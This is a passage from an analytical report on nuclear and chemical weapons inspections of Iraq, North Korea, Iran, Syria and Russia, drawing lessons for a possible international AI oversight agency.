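The freeze covered only plutonium. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the fuel deliveries soon stopped. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. It reprocessed the 8,000 rods and tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

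Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 under another deal and left again in April 2009. Since then the IAEA has had to rely mainly on satellite images. Its Director General was still briefing the Board on the country in March and June 2025, according to the IAEA's chronology.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA wanted a way to visit undeclared places without a confrontation like the one in 1993. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adds it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can make short-notice visits, called complementary access, to check these declarations or clear up a contradiction. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours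 for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for particles of uranium too small to see.

Two-hour access would have helped at Tuwaitha, where the inspectors were already on the site. A secret plant in an ordinary industrial district is harder to inspect, because inspectors first need a reason to go there. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state can refuse to sign it, or sign it and never ratify it, as Iran did.

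A second reform was earlier reporting of new facilities. The original rule, known as Code 3.1, required a state to give the IAEA a new facility's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to accept a modified version, under which they report a facility as soon as they decide to build it. Under a similar rule, an AI agency would learn about a data centre when construction is approved rather than when the chips are almost ready to run.

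### Iran from 2002 to June 2025

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and an undeclared heavy-water plant at Arak. Since Iran had not accepted the modified Code 3.1, the secret construction at Natanz did not by itself break the rules.

Inspectors found the violations when they followed up. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples in August 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

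Iran began applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily that December. In September 2005 the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted for the report. Iran responded the same month by ending its application of the protocol, which had given inspectors their best access.

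That access returned with the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016. Iran also accepted monitoring that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides, such as daily access to Natanz, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and surveillance of uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA put the combined cost of the protocol and the deal's monitoring at €10.4 million a year.

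Inspectors entitled to short-notice access did not always get in quickly. In 2020 Iran kept them out of two suspected undeclared sites for months, until it reached an agreement with the IAEA's new Director General, Rafael Grossi, on 26 August. Inspectors then took samples at one site and scheduled a visit to the other, according to the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. Inspectors also lost access to the centrifuge workshops, so the IAEA can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has. In 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors. But routine inspections of declared material continued, so the IAEA could track the growth of Iran's highly enriched uranium until June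 2025.

Meanwhile, the IAEA was trying to explain uranium traces at several undeclared places. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate over these places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran had argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes and that the IAEA had acknowledged Iran's cooperation with routine inspections. The second point was largely correct, since the dispute was about places Iran had never declared.

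On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

### What inspectors have seen since the bombing

Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and from then on Iran's Supreme National Security Council had to approve any cooperation. Iran said the law was justified because the IAEA had failed to condemn the attacks and because Iran was concerned for the safety of its sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution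 referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

Some inspections nevertheless resumed in late August, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for all the declared facilities. By 12 November, inspectors had visited three facilities at Bushehr and four in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution demanding full information about the uranium. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated and Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

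Inspectors visited every undamaged facility in Iran except one between August 2025 and February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The exception, the Karun power plant, is in the early stages of construction and contains no nuclear material. Inspectors have been confined to Bushehr only since the second round of attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) incorrectly states that they had been only to Bushehr since June 2025.

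| Declared facilities | Number | Inspections, June 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Inspections since 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | 3 | Yes, from August 2025 | Yes, in June and September |
| Tehran reactor and laboratories | 4 | Yes, by November 2025 | None |
| Undamaged research reactors at Isfahan | 4 | Yes, by January 2026 | None |
| Karaj waste store | 1 | Yes, on 15 February 2026 | None |
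| Karun power plant | 1 | None | None |
| Bombed facilities, including Natanz and Fordow | 8 | None | None |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None | None |

The report on those visits is dated 27 February 2026. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Satellite images later showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

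Bushehr was also the only place inspectors visited in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). Visiting it is a poor substitute for inspecting the other sites, because the reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, while the uranium that worries the Board was enriched at Natanz and Fordow.

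Before the first attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further and built the weapons. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but it has not seen any of this stock for almost a year and a half.

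Some of the material may be in tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent before the war. Using commercial satellite images, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around an entrance in February 2026, but it could not tell what the vehicles were doing. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran has said only that the plant was attacked.

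### Iran's reasons for refusing

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, supports Iran's claim that safe access is impossible by citing two rules of treaty law. They allow a state to suspend an obligation when performing it becomes impossible or when circumstances change fundamentally. Najafi added that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was unsafe.

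International judges apply both rules strictly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of them to defend abandoning a dam treaty with Slovakia. Iran's conduct also weakens its case. It let inspectors into 12 undamaged facilities between the two rounds of attacks, and it has sent no written report on the bombed facilities and their uranium, although a report would not endanger any inspector.

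But a truthful report could put the uranium in danger by revealing its location to the IAEA. Iran fears that the United States or Israel would then find out and strike. Grossi attended indirect US–Iranian talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. The bombing started two days after the Geneva meeting. Najafi also accuses the United States of breaking a memorandum signed in Islamabad in June and resuming its attacks three weeks later.

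Grossi replied in a letter of 3 February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. In October he told the Security Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed facilities.

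Blix had given North Korea much the same answer in 1993, when it cited the military exercise. The IAEA can hardly say anything else, because otherwise any government under inspection could cite a threat and refuse access. Yet in both countries, inspectors got their best access after a political deal with the United States that addressed some of the government's other demands. The Agreed Framework brought inspectors back to Yongbyon, and the 2015 deal gave them access to Iran's centrifuge workshops.

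### The charge that inspection data help attackers

In a letter to the IAEA in autumn 2026, Iran complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. It demanded that the IAEA keep its work confidential and prevent anyone from disclosing, misusing or exploiting the data. The IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and said it was ready to resume at short notice. In July 2025, it had already offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, within the limits of the safeguards agreement.

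This does not fully answer Iran's charge, because no inspectorate can prove that none of its staff or member governments will leak. But the attacks do not prove the charge either, because Natanz, Fordow and the Isfahan complex had been publicly known for years, and the United States and Israel have their own satellites and spies.

Iraq is a precedent for using weapons inspections to spy, though the IAEA was not involved. In the 1990s a UN commission called UNSCOM searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The scandal helped to end UNSCOM, and Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out until late 2002.

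An AI agency could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping its most sensitive files on computers inside the inspected country, where inspectors could read but not copy them. This would protect operating details better than locations, because inspectors would remember the locations.

### The debate in Tehran over leaving the treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state whose nuclear plants have been bombed twice could easily make that argument. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports calls to reconsider membership from parliament and from the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader. It presents these calls as a loss of confidence in safeguards. Iran accepted inspections for decades, and the inspected plants were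 bombed anyway.

The government has been more careful, telling the IAEA in November that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed. Najafi's legal argument also only makes sense if Iran remains a party, because it would not need to plead impossibility if it had left.

Leaving would free Iran from accounting to the IAEA for its uranium, though other governments would still hold it responsible for earlier breaches. Russia and China would also find it harder to argue that the matter is a technical one for the IAEA, and the United States and Israel could have a new reason to attack. By preparing exit bills without passing them, Iran can threaten to leave without yet facing these consequences. North Korea made a similar threat in 1993 and got direct talks with the United States within three months.

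### Did membership help or hurt?

People who think membership helped can point to North Korea, where inspectors caught the false declaration within about two months in 1992, more than 14 years before the first bomb test. The freeze then held for eight years. The 5-megawatt reactor could make roughly six kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb, so the freeze prevented perhaps eight bombs' worth from that reactor alone. The two larger reactors never ran. In Iran, outsiders learned about Natanz from exiles, but inspectors followed up the tip and gathered evidence that persuaded even Russia and China in 2006.

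Inspections were only one cause of the delay. North Korea froze its reactor in return for oil and the promise of new reactors. Iran also faced sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists, and the 2015 deal removed most of its enriched uranium. But governments could not have negotiated either deal in the same way without a neutral body to check compliance, and inspectors' early findings had given them a reason to negotiate.

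Critics reply that membership gave these states cover. Their best case is Iraq, whose clean inspection record made it look like a normal customer to the companies that sold it equipment while its scientists worked on a bomb. Inspected governments also learn what inspectors can measure. In 1992, North Korea evidently did not expect laboratories to date its plutonium, and two years later it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the remaining evidence. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, claimed that an Iraqi on the IAEA's staff had taught Iraq's weapons programme how inspections worked, though former colleagues have disputed much of his story.

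The claim about know-how is weaker for uranium enrichment, the central technology. Iran got its centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Pakistan has never joined the NPT. Iraq's electromagnetic method was described in published American documents. Keeping Iran and Iraq out of the IAEA would not have cut off either source, and it would have prevented the inspections that later exposed part of Iran's work.

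The attacks on Iran have given people who oppose joining an AI agency a newer argument. Iran was bombed even though it had let inspectors count its uranium, and North Korea, which expelled inspectors and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked. Israel also destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, while the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. A government considering an AI treaty might decide that staying out is safer.

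The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Israel also bombed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007, so secrecy didn't protect it. North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb, so attacking it was dangerous whether or not it accepted inspections. It is also too early to know how many governments will draw a lesson from Iran, or what lesson they will draw. The bombing of Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating there, but it also ended the monthly checks on the country's uranium.

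India and Pakistan have tried to keep declared nuclear sites from becoming targets. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of their locations every January. Members of an AI agency could make the same promise about declared data centres, but it would have to bind the states most able to attack. The IAEA's General Conference had already passed resolutions calling armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter, and Grossi read them out to the Board on the day the bombing of Iran began.

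## What did the chemical weapons treaty achieve with Syria and Russia as members?

The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, has overseen more disarmament by hostile members than the IAEA has. Its inspectors watched Russia destroy 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes. But Syria hid part of its arsenal and kept using poison gas while a member, and many governments hold Russia responsible for nerve-agent attacks on its opponents.

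### Syria's declared stockpile

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Syria was not yet a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. UN inspectors were already in Damascus, with the government's consent, to investigate earlier allegations. Within weeks they confirmed that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

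The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a disarmament plan with the Americans, and Syria acceded to the treaty on 14 September. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) attributes the decision to Russian and American pressure and Syria's wish to avoid the strikes.

Syria declared 1,328 tonnes of chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. Most were ingredients, because Syria made its sarin shortly before use by mixing isopropanol, an ordinary alcohol, with another chemical. The Arms Control Association puts the amount of isopropanol at about 120 tonnes.

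Syrian personnel began by destroying the equipment for mixing the chemicals and filling munitions. Convoys then had to carry the chemicals through a civil war to the port of Latakia. The most dangerous chemicals were supposed to leave by 31 December 2013 and the rest by 5 February 2014, but the first shipment did not sail until January. The last 7.2 per cent left on 23 June, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014), which ran the operation. An AFP report carried by NDTV attributes the delays to both the war and stalling by President Bashar al-Assad's government.

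An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised all the sulphur mustard and the main sarin ingredient at sea. By February 2015 inspectors had verified the destruction of 98 per cent of the declared chemicals, according to the OPCW's *First of 12 Chemical Weapon Production Facilities in Syria Destroyed* (2015). A company in Texas destroyed the last 75 cylinders, which held hydrogen fluoride, but did not finish until January 2016 because some had corroded badly.

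### What Syria left out

These figures cover only what Syria declared. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, points out that people on social media took the OPCW's certificates to mean Syria had no chemical weapons left. The OPCW already had doubts. When the last cylinders had been destroyed, its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, said his staff were still checking the declaration and dealing with continuing chemical attacks, according to Fox News' *American firm destroys final remnants of Syria's chemical weapons arsenal*.

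Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 problems with Syria's declaration. It has resolved seven, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors have not verified. In one case, Syria said it had never used a certain production plant to make weapons, but inspectors concluded that it had made or loaded nerve agents there. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, which held up talks on the declaration for well over a year.

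The OPCW could show that Syria's declaration was wrong, but it could not find what was missing. The IAEA was in much the same position in North Korea in 1992.

### Chlorine and the first inquiry

Syria could also legally keep chlorine, because it has many civilian uses, including water treatment, and the treaty forbids only its use as a weapon. From 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns in barrel bombs. An AI agency would have a similar problem with compute, because a data centre that trains medical models can also train models for cyberattacks.

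In April 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to determine whether attackers had used chemical weapons. The mission could not name the attackers, so in August 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify them. Russia voted for the mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together.

The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and it blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard attacks. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for a sarin attack that April, which killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

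The evidence on the Khan Shaykhun attack depended partly on Syria's accession to the treaty. The OPCW had kept samples of the methylphosphonyl difluoride that Syria gave up in 2014. Every production process leaves its own impurities, and laboratories found that those in the Syrian samples matched traces from the attack. This indicated that the sarin was very probably made with material from Syria's stockpile. The traces also contained hexamine, which Syria had told the OPCW it added to sarin to absorb acid.

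Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and could not be sure who had handled the samples. The investigators had indeed not gone, because they thought the town too dangerous. The objection about the samples was weaker, because samples that the Syrian government itself handed over from the site also contained sarin and hexamine.

### How the OPCW gained the power to name culprits

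The inquiry could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate, so Russia could end it with a veto. Russia vetoed the first proposed extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, and two more on 16 and 17 November. At least eleven of the fifteen Council members supported each proposal. The inquiry closed when its mandate expired.

The United Kingdom and its allies then turned to the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all OPCW members, where no member has a veto. Any member can ask for a special session, which takes place if a third of the members agree. The Conference tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to allow more negotiation. A decision then passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it, not counting abstentions.

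On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. Fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members supported it, but Russia could not persuade enough others to vote against it.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that giving the OPCW this power amounted to changing the treaty. That mattered because an amendment fails if a single party votes against it. Supporters answered that the treaty already requires the Conference to oversee its implementation and act to ensure compliance, so a Conference decision was enough. An AI agency could avoid this dispute if its founding treaty gave inspectors the power to name violators.

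The new Investigation and Identification Team concluded in its first report, published in April 2020, that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. In later reports, the team blamed Syria for more attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people in April 2018, and blamed the Islamic State for a mustard attack. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

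The vote also made the OPCW more divided. Members did not agree on a budget by consensus again until late 2025, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025). But they kept adopting budgets by vote, so the opponents could not cut off the investigators' money.

### The suspension of Syria

In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the problems with its original declaration. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Syria did not meet any of these demands.

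On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never done this to a member, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Syria remained bound by its obligations, and the OPCW kept its right to inspect.

Losing its vote did not change Syria's behaviour. When Assad fell more than three years later, his government had met none of the conditions for regaining the vote. In a 2025 decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, the Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction from the former Syrian regime".

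### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. The OPCW has said that Syria's treaty obligations remain valid whoever governs the country, so work could begin without a new agreement.

Inspectors have been working in Syria since March 2025. Syria originally declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of these. They found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because security in the region was worsening, and a new team began work in early May.

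That team made the main discovery when it found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), which republishes a UN report. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, puts the total at more than 70 munitions. He says inspectors also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, and he calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

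Inspectors needed help from Syrian officials to find these weapons. Syria's UN representative said the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Under Assad, inspectors had no comparable help and never found the weapons, although they had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014.

In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members in November that this was its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to a report by Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Two days after her speech, the same news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

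The search for Assad-era chemical weapons is far from over. Syria's army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) cites experts who warn that other weapons may still be underground or within reach of thieves.

Members restored Syria's rights before it had met all the conditions that their 2021 decision required it to meet first. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that Syria had not yet met any of them. But in November 2025 the Conference had let the Executive Council take partial progress into account, and the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar and 66 other states sponsored the decision, which passed by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The members were rewarding a new government for its cooperation,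 which would have been harder under a rule that demanded full compliance.

Russia was less positive about the discoveries. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was too quick to assign blame.

### Russia's stockpile and the Novichok attacks

Russia inherited the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons from the Soviet Union, about 30 times the size of Syria's. It destroyed the weapons at seven plants, and inspectors verified the work at each, according to the OPCW. Other countries helped pay for the destruction. The last plant, at Kizner, finished on 27 September 2017. The treaty's original deadline was 2007, but members had extended it. The United States did not finish destroying its own stockpile until 2023.

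Just over five months after the work at Kizner ended, someone smeared a nerve agent on Sergei Skripal's front door in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, survived, as did his daughter. In June 2018 a local man found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying it on her wrist.

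The agent belonged to the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it very pure, but did not say where it came from. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

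In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was soon being treated in a Berlin hospital. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed samples from him and found a nerve agent similar to the known Novichoks. Russia denied poisoning him and said it had seen no proof of a crime.

These attacks suggest that Russia kept the knowledge of how to make chemical weapons and at least a small supply, though they don't show that it kept a military stockpile. Inspectors at its declared plants had little chance of finding something that fits in a perfume bottle. AI inspectors looking for a small data centre or a copied model would face the same problem.

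Members worked together to close a gap in the treaty. Its general ban on chemical weapons had always covered the Novichoks, but they were not on its lists of chemicals that governments must declare. In November 2019 the Conference added them by consensus, using one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia.

### The attempt to break into the OPCW's network

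Four Russian military intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018. They rented a car and parked it outside a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and stealing login details. The OPCW was then working on the Salisbury poisoning, and the attack in Douma had taken place three days before the officers arrived.

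Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught them on 13 April, and the Netherlands put them on a plane home the same day. The Dutch government made the case public in October. One officer had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from a street beside a Russian military intelligence base to a Moscow airport. The group also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez does analyses for the OPCW. Russia called the trip routine and dismissed the accusations as Western "spy mania".

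This case is weaker evidence against admitting hostile states than it first appears. The officers got near the building as visitors to the Netherlands, not through Russia's membership, and a country outside the OPCW could have sent people to the same hotel car park. Russia's attempt to steal the information may suggest that membership alone did not give it what it wanted. An AI agency would need to defend its network against hostile states whether or not it admitted them.

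### Accusations over Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using drones to drop gas grenades into trenches, which forces soldiers into the open. Ukraine counted more than 4,613 cases of chemical use between February 2022 and November 2024, according to Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. Many of the reported cases involve CS, a tear gas. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare.

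In May 2024 the United States made a more serious accusation, that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that such attacks had become widespread.

The OPCW's own findings are narrower. At Ukraine's request, it reported three times between November 2024 and June 2025 on samples from the front line. Each time its laboratories found CS, confirming that a banned weapon was on the battlefield. The OPCW did not say who had used it, because Ukraine had not asked it to.

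In November 2026, Ukraine called on the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. The 2018 decision allows the OPCW to help identify attackers outside Syria if the country where the attack happened asks. Ukraine can use this rule because it is a member, and Russia cannot veto the request.

Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them with Western support. It planned to present evidence to the OPCW in November 2026 and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to the Moscow newspaper Izvestia. In October, Russia and 17 other states asked the UN to review how it investigates chemical attacks, according to Vesti, the state broadcaster's website. Although Russia calls the OPCW compromised, it still takes its accusations there, and a visit would give outsiders a chance to test them.

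### Russia's four lost elections

Russia sat on the OPCW's Executive Council from the organisation's foundation in 1997 until May 2024. The Council's 41 seats are divided by region, with five for Eastern Europe. Regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance, but since 2023 there have been more Eastern European candidates than vacant seats, so the whole Conference has had to choose among them.

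| Election | Elected from Eastern Europe | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania | Lost; count not given in the reports |
| November 2024 | Czech Republic (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | Lost; count not given in the reports |
| 24 November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote* reported Russia's first defeat, and Krychkovska's (2025) *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reported the third. The 2026 figures come from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha. The Russian state agency Sputnik confirms that Poland and Estonia won and Russia lost, but gives no vote counts.

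Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, complained that countries with shared military and political obligations, evidently meaning NATO, would now hold more than a third of the Council's seats. Decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one. A bloc of that size could stop a decision that Russia wanted, but it would need another 14 votes to pass one of its own.

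Tarabrin also called the voting formula unfair because it forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their opponents, according to Vesti. The three totals for 2026 are consistent with this, since they add up to 274, or two votes for each of 137 members. If every ballot had to name two countries, each of Russia's 46 supporters also had to choose Poland or Estonia. But the other 91 members must have voted for both Poland and Estonia, so Russia would have lost to each by 91 to 46 even without the forced votes.

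His claim that the result departs from the treaty's principles is stronger. Under the treaty, one of the five Eastern European seats should "as a rule" go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, which points to Russia. That wording allows exceptions, but after four defeats in a row, Russia's exclusion begins to look like the norm.

Russia is still a full member of the OPCW. It votes in the Conference, has to accept inspections, and has not had its rights suspended. The other members have used elections to keep it out of the OPCW's leadership, without needing the two-thirds vote required for a suspension. Members of an AI agency could do the same if its council were elected, but not if major powers had permanent seats.

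### Iran inside, North Korea outside

Iran joined the treaty in 1997. Iraq had attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians with mustard and nerve agents during the war of 1980 to 1988, and Iran often speaks for the victims of chemical weapons. It told the OPCW that it had developed the ability to make such weapons late in the war and had ended the programme afterwards. Inspectors verified the destruction of its former production facilities, and they visit its declared civilian chemical plants.

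The United States says this account is incomplete. In 2018 it accused Iran of failing to declare a production facility and chemical shells that Iran had sent to Libya in the 1980s. Libya's new government found and declared such shells after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. The United States also suspects Iran of developing weapons from drugs that act on the brain, such as relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. Iran rejects the accusations, and the OPCW has never found Iran in breach of the treaty. That is weak evidence of innocence, because routine inspections cover only declared plants, and no member has ever demanded a short-notice challenge inspection in Iran or anywhere else.

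North Korea has never signed the treaty, even though this means members may not sell it certain chemicals. It denies having chemical weapons, but South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that it has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes. The two figures differ by almost twice Syria's declared stockpile, and no inspector has ever visited a North Korean chemical plant to narrow the estimate.

The clearest public evidence of North Korean chemical weapons comes from an attack in Malaysia. In February 2017 two women rubbed the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Malaysian chemists identified the VX. Malaysian police named several North Korean suspects, most of whom had already flown home, and North Korea denied responsibility.

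Outsiders therefore know much more about Iran's chemical industry than about North Korea's, but mostly about the parts Iran has chosen to declare. If North Korea joined, it would have to declare its weapons and production plants within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. It might lie, as Syria did, but inspectors could compare its declaration with samples, documents and defectors' accounts. Today they have no declaration to check and no right to enter the country.

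## Does membership restrain hostile states, or do mainly willing states join?

Nearly all members of the NPT have kept its central promise. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from a Washington think tank, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. But this record may reflect selection, because governments choose which treaties to join. It would look much the same if the treaty had no effect and the countries that joined had never wanted a bomb.

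### An invented treaty with 100 states

Suppose 100 states could build a certain weapon, and 20 of them want to. A treaty bans the weapon and 80 states join, including five of those 20, which give in to pressure from their allies. Two of the five then drop their programmes because of the treaty, and the other three cheat.

| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Never wanted the weapon | 75, none build it | 5, none build it |
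| Wanted the weapon | 5, of which 3 build it | 15, all build it |

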